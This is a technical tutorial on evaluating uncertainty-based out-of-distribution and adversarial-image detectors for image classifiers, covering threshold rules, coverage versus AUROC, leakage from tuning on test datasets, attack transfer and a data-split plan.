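A deployed classifier needs a threshold on its uncertainty score to decide when to abstain. Coverage is the share of a test set that the model classifies without abstaining. It should be high on the ID set and low on the OOD set.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the threshold in use is poor. In an example that Barker and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, an evidential model trained on MNIST had an AUROC of 96.59% for detecting attacked images. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 96.61% of the digits but also 52.21% of the attacked images. Most digits had extremely low uncertainty, so the attacked images usually scored higher than the digits even though about half of them were still below the threshold.

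Results can also look too good if the threshold changes with the OOD set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually treat each pair of in-distribution and OOD sets as a separate problem. In real use, nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive next, so a system has to use one threshold for all images.

### Three rules for choosing a threshold

The evaluator should choose the threshold on validation images, which are separate from the test images, and then leave it fixed. There are three main options:

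- **The 95% rule** accepts 95% of the ID validation images.
- **The gap rule** maximises ID coverage minus OOD coverage on validation images of both kinds. With ID as the positive class, this gap is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR).
- **The error rule** sets the highest tolerable error rate among accepted ID predictions, then accepts as many images as possible within that limit.

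The fifteen invented scores from the previous section show how much these rules can differ. The ID images scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, the OOD images 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and the adversarial images 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.55. For the error rule, suppose the classifier mislabels only the ID image that scored 0.20 and the tolerated error rate is 10%.

| Rule | Accepts scores up to | ID coverage | OOD coverage | Adversarial coverage |
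|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% rule | 0.60 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Gap rule | 0.30 | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Error rule | 0.10 | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The gap is 80 points at a threshold of 0.30 and 60 points at 0.60, so the gap rule selects 0.30, which rejects one ID image and two OOD images that 0.60 would accept. The 0.30 threshold still accepts three of the five adversarial images. Any threshold that rejected all five would also reject every ID image, because an adversarial image has the lowest score.

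The 95% rule needs no OOD images, and we know in advance that people will have to check about one familiar image in twenty. With 2,000 validation images, the true ID coverage can differ from 95% by about one percentage point either way by chance. But the rule puts no limit on OOD coverage, as the earlier result for ODIN on SVHN showed.

The gap rule treats a point of ID coverage as worth exactly a point of OOD coverage, which is rarely what a user wants. Let q be the share of incoming images that are OOD, r the cost of rejecting an ID image and a the cost of accepting an OOD image. Leaving aside mistakes on ID images, the average cost per image is

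(1 − q) · r · (1 − ID coverage) + q · a · (OOD coverage).

The gap rule minimises this loss only if q · a equals (1 − q) · r. If 1% of incoming images are OOD, accepting one would have to be 99 times as bad as rejecting an ID image. Someone who can estimate q, a and r should minimise the formula directly.

The error rule comes closest to what most users care about, but its limit holds only for images like those in the validation set. Every accepted OOD image counts as an error. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of ID images and 10% of OOD images, and 2% of the accepted ID images are misclassified. The error rate among all accepted images is then 2.6% if 5% of incoming images are OOD, and 5.0% if 20% are.

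Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the 95% rule with a threshold based on OOD validation images. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD validation set. They chose the threshold at which the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected equalled the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted, then applied it to three other OOD sets. Besides ODIN, they tested SNGP, a network whose uncertainty is meant to rise with distance from the training data.

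| Detector and threshold | ID coverage | Tiny ImageNet coverage | LSUN coverage | SVHN coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% rule | 95.00% | 4.30% | 11.40% | 50.92% |
| ODIN, set with CIFAR-100 | 80.44% | 0.46% | 1.88% | 17.00% |
| SNGP, 95% rule | 95.00% | 14.11% | 5.02% | 4.95% |
| SNGP, set with CIFAR-100 | 83.78% | 3.19% | 0.89% | 0.77% |

CIFAR-100 is hard to tell from CIFAR-10, so it produced a strict threshold that worked well on the other sets but lowered ID coverage by 11 to 15 points. On SVHN, this threshold reduced OOD coverage by only about four points for SNGP, compared with 34 points for ODIN. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold either on ID images or on a separate OOD set not used in the final test, which is a form of tuning with its own rules.

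### A worked case: C-EDL

Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning (C-EDL), the method of Barker and colleagues, adds a check to an evidential model that someone has already trained. It makes five versions of each image, using small rotations, shifts and noise that should not change the class, and runs the model on each. It then averages the Dirichlet parameters and computes a conflict score C from two quantities. C_intra measures how much the parameter for each class varies between versions, and C_inter measures how far the model supports competing classes within a version. With the settings in the study, the formula is

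C = C_intra + C_inter − C_intra · C_inter − ½(C_intra − C_inter)².

Finally, the method multiplies every averaged parameter by exp(−C). For one picture of a coat, C was 0.341, so the parameters shrank to 71% of their average. For the example digits that Barker and colleagues show, C was at most 0.001, so the parameters barely changed.

This last step shrinks all the parameters by the same factor, so it doesn't change the predicted class, the expected probabilities or their entropy. C-EDL therefore needs a score that depends on the total evidence. Barker and colleagues mainly use differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is.

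They tested the method on six pairs of datasets, training a small network with two convolutional blocks ten times for each pair. The sixth pair combines Oxford Flowers, photographs of 102 kinds of flower, with Deep Weeds, photographs of Australian weeds. They set a separate threshold for each method on each pair by applying the gap rule to that pair's validation images. The main attack was PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0 for the MNIST pairs and 0.1 for the others, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

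The table gives the results from their 2025 preprint, with the plain evidential model on the left of each arrow and C-EDL on the right. The figures for MNIST with Fashion-MNIST are the same in the ICLR presentation. The last column gives the gap between ID coverage and OOD coverage in percentage points, calculated from those two columns.

| ID and OOD sets | ID coverage (%) | OOD coverage (%) | Adversarial coverage (%) | ID minus OOD |
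|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 96.61 → 94.18 | 2.52 → 2.00 | 52.21 → 15.51 | 94.1 → 92.2 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 95.42 → 92.42 | 3.23 → 1.90 | 20.88 → 3.01 | 92.2 → 90.5 |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 92.73 → 89.89 | 10.74 → 8.93 | 7.81 → 1.41 | 82.0 → 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.34 → 54.70 | 10.91 → 4.69 | 20.00 → 1.25 | 56.4 → 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.33 → 53.18 | 17.24 → 9.61 | 14.02 → 3.17 | 46.1 → 43.6 |
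| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 63.67 → 47.50 | 8.87 → 1.78 | 13.57 → 1.93 | 54.8 → 45.7 |

C-EDL accepts far fewer attacked images on every pair, but it also accepts fewer ID images. The drop in accepted ID images is two to three percentage points on the pairs with MNIST and 10 to 16 points on the others. The loss on CIFAR-10 with SVHN, which Barker and colleagues call negligible, is almost a fifth of the ID images that the plain model accepts.

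The last column is the quantity that the gap rule is supposed to maximise, and the plain model does better on all six pairs. On unattacked images, C-EDL therefore lowered OOD coverage by less than it lowered ID coverage. C-EDL can still be the better choice if accepting an OOD image is costly enough. For CIFAR-10 with SVHN, it lowers ID coverage by 12.6 points and OOD coverage by 6.2 points. If 1% of incoming images were from SVHN, the cost formula above would favour C-EDL only if accepting one of them cost more than about 200 times as much as rejecting a CIFAR-10 image.

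### Which images the accuracy figures include

Barker and colleagues also report ID accuracy of about 95% to 100% for almost every method, and conclude that none of the methods harms classification. These figures almost certainly include only the accepted images. One version of C-EDL, which uses dropout instead of altered images, scored 100% on Oxford Flowers in all ten runs while accepting 42.33% of the test images. A small network trained from scratch could not plausibly classify every test image correctly among 102 kinds of flower.

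Accuracy also rose with abstention in a comparison between C-EDL and EDL++, a variant that averages the altered versions but leaves out the conflict step. The conflict step cannot change the predicted class, so both methods should have about the same accuracy on the full test set. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, however, EDL++ had an accuracy of 97.29% at an ID coverage of 60.53%, and C-EDL had an accuracy of 97.98% at 54.70%.

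Accuracy on accepted images is useful, but it rises when a model abstains on difficult ones. Multiplying it by ID coverage gives the share of all ID images that the model accepts and classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, this share is 64.6% for the plain model (67.34% coverage × 95.88% accuracy) and 53.6% for C-EDL (54.70% × 97.98%). C-EDL would seem the more useful classifier on ID images if only accuracy were reported.

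### Why adversarial coverage depends on the OOD set

The evidence indicates that Barker and colleagues attacked the OOD images rather than the ID images in their MNIST experiments. The MNIST digits are the same in all three experiments, yet the plain model's adversarial coverage is 52.21%, 20.88% or 7.81%, depending on the OOD set. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the plain model accepted only 1.16% of the images attacked with a budget of 0.1. Such a small change would leave most digits easy to recognise, and the model accepted 96.61% of the unaltered digits. One of the paper's figures also shows the attack on a Fashion-MNIST image.

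The three adversarial sets therefore contain different images. The threshold also differs, because the gap rule used a different OOD set each time. Barker and colleagues report the average margin between the score and the threshold, which is positive on the accepted side. Readers can use these margins to estimate the effects of the images and the threshold separately.

The average margin for the MNIST digits was 3.17 in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, 2.47 with KMNIST and 1.83 with EMNIST. The models learned the same digits in the same way, so their average scores on digits should be about equal. The threshold must then have been stricter than in the Fashion-MNIST experiment by about 0.70 with KMNIST and 1.34 with EMNIST. Adding these amounts to the margins of the attacked images gives roughly the margins they would have had under the Fashion-MNIST threshold.

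| OOD set | Adversarial coverage | Average margin of attacked images | Same margin at the Fashion-MNIST threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.21% | −2.89 | −2.89 |
| KMNIST | 20.88% | −3.70 | −3.00 |
| EMNIST | 7.81% | −5.70 | −4.36 |

The stricter threshold accounts for most of the difference in the average margin for KMNIST and about half of it for EMNIST, where the images account for the rest. Average margins do not determine coverage exactly, but both causes matter. To separate their effects on coverage, the evaluator would apply one threshold to all three attacked sets.

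The EMNIST threshold is also affected by digits in the OOD set. Barker and colleagues used the version of EMNIST with 47 classes, ten of which are the digits 0 to 9. About 21% of the OOD images therefore belong to classes the model was trained on, and an ideal model would accept them. The gap rule treats accepting these images as a mistake, which pushes the threshold towards rejecting digits. An OOD coverage of 8.93% is therefore not necessarily better than one of 10.74%.

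Adversarial coverage can also be lower than OOD coverage. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, C-EDL accepted 9.61% of the unaltered OOD images and 3.17% of the attacked ones. An attacker would have gotten more images accepted by leaving them unaltered, so this attack was far from the worst case.

### Comparing methods at the same ID coverage

A method that abstains more often will usually have lower OOD and adversarial coverage, even if its scores are no better. Matching the ID coverage removes this advantage:

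1. Choose a target, such as 95% ID coverage.
2. For each method, find the threshold that accepts that share of the ID validation images.
3. Measure OOD and adversarial coverage at those thresholds.
4. Repeat for several targets and plot the results, in case the better method changes.

The evaluator can reuse the attacked images, because an attack on the model's loss does not depend on the threshold.

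The published figures do not include this comparison, and other results cannot fully replace it. For MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, C-EDL's ID coverage was 94.18%. If the plain model's threshold were tightened to give the same ID coverage, its AUROC of 96.59% would be consistent with adversarial coverage anywhere from almost 0% to 52%.

Some results at nearly equal ID coverage suggest that most of the gain on this pair is real. When Barker and colleagues used total evidence as the plain model's score, the model accepted 95.97% of the digits and 43.41% of the attacked images. With mutual information as the score, it accepted 95.83% and 49.13%. A version of C-EDL that used only rotations of up to five degrees accepted 95.72% of the digits and 18.55% of the attacked images. A difference of a quarter of a point or less in ID coverage is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 to 30 points in adversarial coverage.

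However, the conflict step contributed little of that gain. EDL++, which only averages the altered versions, accepted 94.93% of the digits, 1.96% of the clothes and 16.43% of the attacked images. The full method accepted 94.18%, 2.00% and 15.51%.

The AUROCs from the ICLR presentation also favour C-EDL, including on unattacked clothes, where it scored 99.84% against 98.42% for the plain model. This seems to conflict with the smaller gap in the results table. An AUROC of 99.84% requires a threshold that gives a gap of at least 94.3 points, but the study's threshold gave 92.2. If both results describe the same scores, C-EDL's threshold was stricter than necessary on the test images, and matching the ID coverage might make C-EDL look better.

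Random abstention is a simple baseline for CIFAR-10 with SVHN. Withholding 19% of the plain model's accepted predictions at random would reduce its ID coverage from 67.34% to 54.70%, its OOD coverage from 10.91% to 8.9%, and its adversarial coverage from 20.00% to 16.2%. C-EDL did much better, with OOD coverage of 4.69% and adversarial coverage of 1.25%. But a stricter threshold on the plain model's own score should also beat random abstention, and the published figures do not show by how much.

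The median smoothing defence of Kopetzki and colleagues is a stronger competitor to C-EDL on this pair. It takes the median uncertainty over many noisy copies of an image. In the tests by Barker and colleagues, it lowered adversarial coverage from 20.00% to 3.32% and reduced ID coverage by less than two points. OOD coverage hardly changed and stayed above 10%. Someone worried only about this attack could therefore get most of C-EDL's benefit from median smoothing and still accept 65.57% of the ID images.

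On Oxford Flowers with Deep Weeds, R-EDL, an evidential model by Chen, Gao and Xu, was clearly better than C-EDL. R-EDL accepted 64.78% of the ID images, 2.34% of the OOD images and 1.25% of the attacked images, while C-EDL accepted 47.50%, 1.78% and 1.93%. The difference in OOD coverage was much smaller than the variation between training runs. Tightening R-EDL's threshold to match C-EDL's ID coverage could only reduce the share of attacked images it accepted.

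### AUTC and the objections to it

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed AUTC, the metric from the previous section, because they think that a detector that is very sensitive to its threshold on one test set is unlikely to cope with the more varied images it will meet in use. Another way to write its formula is

(1 − average gap) / 2,

where the gap is again ID coverage minus OOD coverage, and the average runs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The gap rule looks for the largest gap, and AUTC uses the average one. In the fifteen-score example, the largest gap is 0.80 and the average is 0.40, which gives the AUTC of 0.30 calculated earlier.

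The largest gap can be wide even when the average gap is small. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine sets of scores, one of which had an AUROC above 95% but the worst AUTC of the nine. Its scores worked well in a narrow range of thresholds and badly everywhere else.

They acknowledge two limitations of AUTC besides its dependence on the scale of the scores. It rewards scores near 0 and 1, so it penalises a detector that reports well-calibrated probabilities that an image is OOD. It also gives equal weight to rejected ID images and accepted OOD images.

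The dependence on scale is the most serious problem, because a developer can improve AUTC without improving the detector. A steep S-shaped function could move every score below 0.32 close to 0 and every score above it close to 1, without changing their order. In the fifteen-score example, this would lower AUTC from 0.30 to about 0.10, but the 95% rule would still accept the same images. A threshold is fragile when many images score close to it. Stretching the scale does not make it less fragile, because the same number of images would still switch between accepted and rejected when ID coverage moves by a percentage point.

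AUTC depends on the scale of the scores, which can change how two methods compare. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN, at 26.42% against 33.57% (lower is better), mainly because its scores on ID images were very close to 0, while ODIN's averaged about 0.45. But ODIN had the better AUROC, at 99.11% against 97.38%, and with the 95% rule it accepted 4.30% of the OOD images, compared with 14.11% for SNGP. Differential entropy, the score used for C-EDL, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so its AUTC would depend on how the evaluator rescaled it.

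Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC together with results at a fixed threshold. Reporting OOD and adversarial coverage at several nearby levels of ID coverage, such as 93%, 95% and 97%, measures sensitivity to the threshold more directly. These figures do not depend on the scale of the scores, and they show how much coverage would change if the threshold were slightly wrong.

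## Keeping the test sets out of tuning

Besides a threshold, many uncertainty scores need constants or weights, which researchers often set using OOD or attacked images. If those images come from the same dataset or attack as the test images, a high AUROC may show only that the score can recognise that dataset or attack.

The amount of fitting varies a great deal:

- **A constant.** Many scores have one or two. The threshold that Barker and colleagues set for C-EDL on each pair's validation images is also a single fitted number.
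- **Layer weights.** A score that adds up measurements from several layers of the network needs one weight per layer.
- **A combiner.** This merges several scores into one, either as a weighted sum or with a small extra network.
- **A training loss.** If outlier images enter the loss, they affect every weight in the classifier.

### Early practice: ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to softmax confidence. It divides the raw outputs by a temperature T,

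p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and it shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest p_k. The shift tends to raise confidence more on ID images than on OOD images, so it widens the gap between them.

Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose T and ε. They tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. Each OOD set could therefore have its own constants, but a deployed system has to use the same ones for every image.

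The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues has more parameters to fit, with one weight per layer. They fitted these weights by logistic regression on a validation set of 1,000 images from each ID and OOD pair, then tested the detector on other images from the same pair.

Liang and colleagues checked whether ODIN's constants carry over, and concluded that the choice of tuning set appeared unimportant. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of their seven tuning sets gave the same results. The exception was a cropped version of LSUN. ODIN accepted 8.1% of the cropped LSUN images when tuned on that set, and 13.8% when tuned on any other. With a wide ResNet, it accepted 21.8% when tuned on cropped LSUN, and between 28% and 31% when tuned on the other sets. The check was also narrow, because the seven sets were two versions of Tiny ImageNet, two of LSUN, another collection of scenes and two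 kinds of random noise.

House numbers from SVHN were a harder test. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) set both detectors' parameters without OOD images. They fixed T at 1,000, gave all layers equal weight, and chose from six values the ε that most increased the average score on ID validation images. The table compares their AUROCs with those Lee and colleagues published for the tuned versions.

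| ID and OOD sets | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, no OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, no OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 93.8% | 85.6% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100, resized Tiny ImageNet | 85.2% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.5% | 89.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

On CIFAR-100 with SVHN, both methods lost about seven to eight points. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the share of SVHN images rejected fell from 70.6% to 35.3% for ODIN and from 82.5% to 43.3% for the Mahalanobis detector. The two research groups trained their own networks, which probably explains part of the differences and may also be why ODIN improved on Tiny ImageNet without any tuning on it.

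Hsu and colleagues also developed a classifier that learns a separate scaling factor for each image instead of using a fixed temperature. It reached 95.9% on CIFAR-100 with SVHN, so a method can do well on this pair without OOD images. However, they used the same ID images to choose ε and to compute the final AUROC. With only six values to choose from, this probably raised the AUROC very little, but it is easy to avoid.

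### A designated validation set

Zhang and colleagues say this early tuning leads to overoptimistic results, and OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes. For ImageNet-1K, they are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues chose OOD validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. They also use the validation images to choose which saved version of a network to keep after training.

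This prevents tuning a score on the test classes. But Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O are also test sets in the benchmark, so the validation images still share a source with some of the test images. Whether that matters depends on how closely tuning can fit the score to the validation images.

### How a score can learn the dataset

Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier happens to place most SVHN house numbers near its "bottle" class. A fit that can use the distance to each class separately may learn to flag any image that lies near "bottle" in the same way. This rule would work on held-out SVHN images but would be useless for a photograph of tree bark. Testing on held-out images from the same dataset can show that a fit has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned what the dataset looks like.

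Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fitted the same kind of score in two ways:

- **Within-dataset:** w(t) is the AUROC on B and t_b after fitting on A and t_a.
- **Hold-out:** h(t) is the AUROC on B and t_b after fitting on A and the first halves of all the *other* OOD datasets.

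Both versions face the same test images. The only difference is whether the fit has seen other images from the target dataset. The average difference over the set T of OOD datasets is the inflation:

I = (1/|T|) Σ_t (w(t) − h(t)).

The experiment covered 11 public ImageNet checkpoints with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures with six OOD datasets. Lee and Kang trained each CIFAR-100 architecture three times.

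They also needed a reference score that fits nothing to OOD data. Let d_c be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the average of class c. Their reference, VarRatio, is

log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c).

This score is high when an image is far from even its nearest class and about equally far from all the classes. Computing it requires only the training images and their labels. It is a strong baseline because its average AUROC was higher than that of Mahalanobis++, a recent improvement on the Mahalanobis detector, for 16 of the 17 networks.

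The table gives average AUROCs. The two distance measures come from VarRatio and are combined as min_c d_c − α Var_c d_c, where α is a constant. "Reported" is the within-dataset result, except in the second row, where the constant comes from OpenOOD's designated validation set.

| What the score uses | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
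| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Two distance measures, α from the designated set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| Two distance measures, α from the target dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 scores, weighted sum | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 scores, small network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, weighted sum | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

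The weighted sum of all features would look close to perfect on ImageNet if it were tested only on the datasets it was fitted to. It beats VarRatio by 9.78 points on those datasets, but by only 2.52 points on a new one. On CIFAR-100, it beats VarRatio by 13.67 points on the datasets it was fitted to and trails it by 6.14 points on a new one. Measured by FPR95, the weighted sum accepted 5.0% of OOD images from a fitted dataset and 35.3% from a new one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 26.2% and 79.8%.

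Tuning a single constant is much safer. Picking α on the target dataset inflated AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100, while picking it on the designated validation set did not inflate it. The validation set is also one of the five or six test sets, so the second result is not a perfectly clean test, but one number can encode little about a dataset. A constant chosen for one network may still not suit another. The best α was 0.0761 for one ResNet-50 and 0.0073 for another that differed only in how it was trained, so copying the value from a paper can be worse than choosing it again.

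The largest effects come from scores with far more adjustable parameters than ODIN's two constants or a few layer weights, so they don't show that published results for ODIN or layer-weighted detectors are off by 20 points. They are still a strong reason to distrust a combiner or feature-based detector that was tested only on other images from the same OOD datasets used to tune it.

### Why the number of parameters matters less than the input

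Using a smaller model made little difference to inflation in Lee and Kang's ImageNet test, even though inflation looks like ordinary overfitting. They kept the same 13 scores as input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. Inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the held-out AUROC fell slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

The information given to the score made a bigger difference. In one experiment, the input was a list of an image's distances to all the classes, plus the overall size of its features. One version kept the distances in class order, so the fit could learn to respond to a specific class such as "bottle". The other sorted them from smallest to largest, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Both versions used the same numbers and fitting method. Sorting cut inflation from 8.33 to 3.11 points on ImageNet and from 16.83 to 6.83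 on CIFAR-100, and inflation fell for all 17 networks.

For a weighted sum, some geometry explains the result. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of OOD dataset t, in the space of the inputs and adjusted for their spread. The best direction for detecting t points along Δ_t, and a within-dataset fit finds it. A hold-out fit finds the average direction of the other datasets instead. If θ_t is the angle between the two directions, the loss in separation is

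‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t),

measured in standard deviations of the score. If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction from the ID images, cos θ_t would be 1 and nothing would be lost.

In one ImageNet fit, the 13 scores had an average displacement of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, which gives a loss of about 0.18. In another, 13 random combinations of the features had a displacement of only 0.55 and a cosine of 0.403, which gives a loss of about 0.33. The features separated the sets less well to begin with and still lost more on a new dataset, because each dataset lay in its own direction. Over 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. The formula uses only the fitting images, so a researcher can spot a risky fit before running any test.

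Fitting on more OOD datasets reduces inflation. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, it fell from 13.65 points with one dataset to 8.33 with four, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 25.93 with one to 16.83 with five. Inflation was still falling on both benchmarks at the largest number of datasets available, so these results don't show how many would be enough.

### Testing on a different attack

A detector fitted on adversarial images made with PGD may learn the traces PGD leaves and miss attacks that leave different traces, so its test set should include attacks that were not used to fit it.

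Lee and colleagues ran this experiment in 2018. They fitted each detector on 10% of the test images, with attacked copies, and tested it on the other 90%. They compared their detector with two earlier ones, LID and KD+PU. LID estimates how many dimensions an image's neighbours occupy in feature space, and KD+PU combines the density of nearby training features with softmax confidence. The unseen attacks were BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary; and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The number before each arrow comes from fitting on that column's attack, and the number after it comes from fitting on FGSM alone.

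| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.57% → 98.91% | 91.57% → 78.06% | 95.84% → 93.90% |
| LID | 96.28% → 95.38% | 88.51% → 71.86% | 82.23% → 77.53% |
| KD+PU | 82.28% → 16.16% | 81.07% → 76.80% | 55.93% → 56.30% |

The Mahalanobis detector transferred well to two of the attacks but lost more than 13 points on DeepFool. KD+PU fell to 16.16% on BIM, so it ranked most attacked images as more normal than clean ones. BIM is close to FGSM in its method, yet this detector did worst on BIM. FGSM's single step may leave an image in a sparse region of feature space, while BIM's repeated steps may push it into a dense region that belongs to the wrong class.

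Later studies also found that transfer to other attacks varies. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on 51 measurements of the image itself, such as its high-frequency content. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.75% on the attack used in training and from 86.17% to 99.6% on others.

Testing a detector on many unseen attacks can still be an easy test if most of them resemble the attack used in training. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM, but most of those attacks are variants of FGSM. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, the macro-F1 score (an average over the clean and attacked classes) was 84.39%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language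 Models*, trained a detector on PGD and report that it kept much of its performance on four other attacks. One of these was AutoAttack, which includes PGD. Another was a flow-based attack, which is a better test of transfer because it moves parts of the image instead of changing pixel values.

Training a detector on a mixture of attacks and then reporting results for each one separately does not test whether it transfers to unseen attacks. *NeuroTrace* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly and adds a stricter test, in which the detector is trained only on attacks that use the model's gradients and tested on attacks that do not, and then the reverse.

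The attacked network can also differ between fitting and testing. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), one of the older detectors was 71% accurate on unseen Carlini and Wagner images made to attack the network used in fitting, but 54% accurate, close to guessing, on images made to attack a different network. The accuracy of the paper's own method fell from 97.5% to 95%.

### Models trained with outlier images

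Some methods show the classifier OOD images during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained models against an additional set of outlier images and found that this significantly improved detection, including of kinds of outlier that the model had not seen. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the loss as the sum of two averages:

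average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + λ · average over outliers of CE(f(x), uniform).

CE is the cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, and with ten classes that minimum is 2.30. If the model gives an outlier a 91% probability of belonging to one class and 1% for each of the others, that outlier contributes 4.15.

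The outlier images used in training must be separate from the OOD test set, or the test becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that in the first version of OpenOOD, some outlier classes also appeared in the test sets. Version 1.5 uses outlier classes that do not overlap with the test classes. For ImageNet-200, a benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes, the outliers come from the other 800 classes. There is no outlier set for ImageNet-1K.

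Separate classes may not be enough, given what Lee and Kang found. If the outliers and a test set share a source or a method of resizing, a model could learn to be unsure about images with that appearance. A paper that trains with outliers should therefore state:

- the name and size of the outlier set, and how the researchers removed classes that overlap with the ID and test classes
- whether any OOD test set comes from the same source
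- the value of λ, and which images they used to choose it
- the result for the same network trained without outliers.

Its results should also go in a separate part of any comparison table, because the task is harder for models trained and tuned without outliers.

### A split plan

The table assigns each set of images one job, with CIFAR-10 as the example.

| Images | Job | CIFAR-10 example |
|---|---|---|
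| ID training | Train the classifier and compute class averages | 50,000 training images |
| Outlier training, if needed | Enter the training loss | Small photographs from classes absent from every test set |
| ID validation | Set constants, choose a checkpoint, set the threshold | 1,000 images taken from the test set |
| OOD validation | Help set one or two constants | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images |
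| Attacked validation | Fit an attack detector | The ID validation images, altered with PGD |
| ID test | Final result, once | The other 9,000 test images |
| OOD test | Final result, once | CIFAR-100, SVHN, Textures and Places365 |
| Adversarial test | Final result, once | The ID test images, altered with other attacks as well as PGD |

Tiny ImageNet is not among the OOD test sets here because it supplied the validation images. An evaluator who includes it for comparison with earlier papers should mark that result and leave it out of the average. For the adversarial sets, the evaluator should split the original images into validation and test sets before attacking them, so that a photograph and its altered copies stay in the same set.

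A score with more than one or two fitted numbers needs OOD images from several sources, and there may not be enough datasets to keep some for validation only. The hold-out protocol of Lee and Kang solves this by rotation:

1. Split every OOD dataset into a fitting half and a test half.
2. Leave one dataset out, and fit the score on the ID validation images and the fitting halves of the others.
3. Compute the metrics on the ID test images and the test half of the dataset left out.
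4. Repeat for each dataset, and report every result as well as the average.

The same rotation can be applied to an attack detector. Each round leaves out a whole family of attacks, so that a detector tested on FGSM is not tuned on BIM, the iterative version of FGSM.

The evaluator should write down the constants, the threshold and the list of metrics before opening the test sets. If a test result leads to a change in the method, that test set has become validation data, and the new version needs a different test set.

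## Checking whether a good adversarial result can be believed

An uncertainty score can separate attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly and still give little protection, because the result applies only to the attack tested. Detection looks easy when the attack is too weak to find the most damaging images, or when it tries only to change the predicted class and leaves the uncertainty free to rise. Someone trying to fool the system would seek both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score. A claim about adversarial images therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the whole system, including the score.

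Carlini and Wagner (2017) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that an attacker could bypass all ten detection methods they studied. Many later papers still tested only fixed attacks aimed at changing the predicted label.

### Post-hoc detectors under label attacks

Post-hoc detectors are scores added to a classifier after training. The table gives AUROCs for five of the 16 detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, using attacks that targeted only the classifier. PGD and FGSM had an L∞ budget of 4/255.

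| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| KNN | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| ViM | 5.16% | 71.31% | 59.88% |
| ASH | 0.19% | 69.99% | 60.88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |

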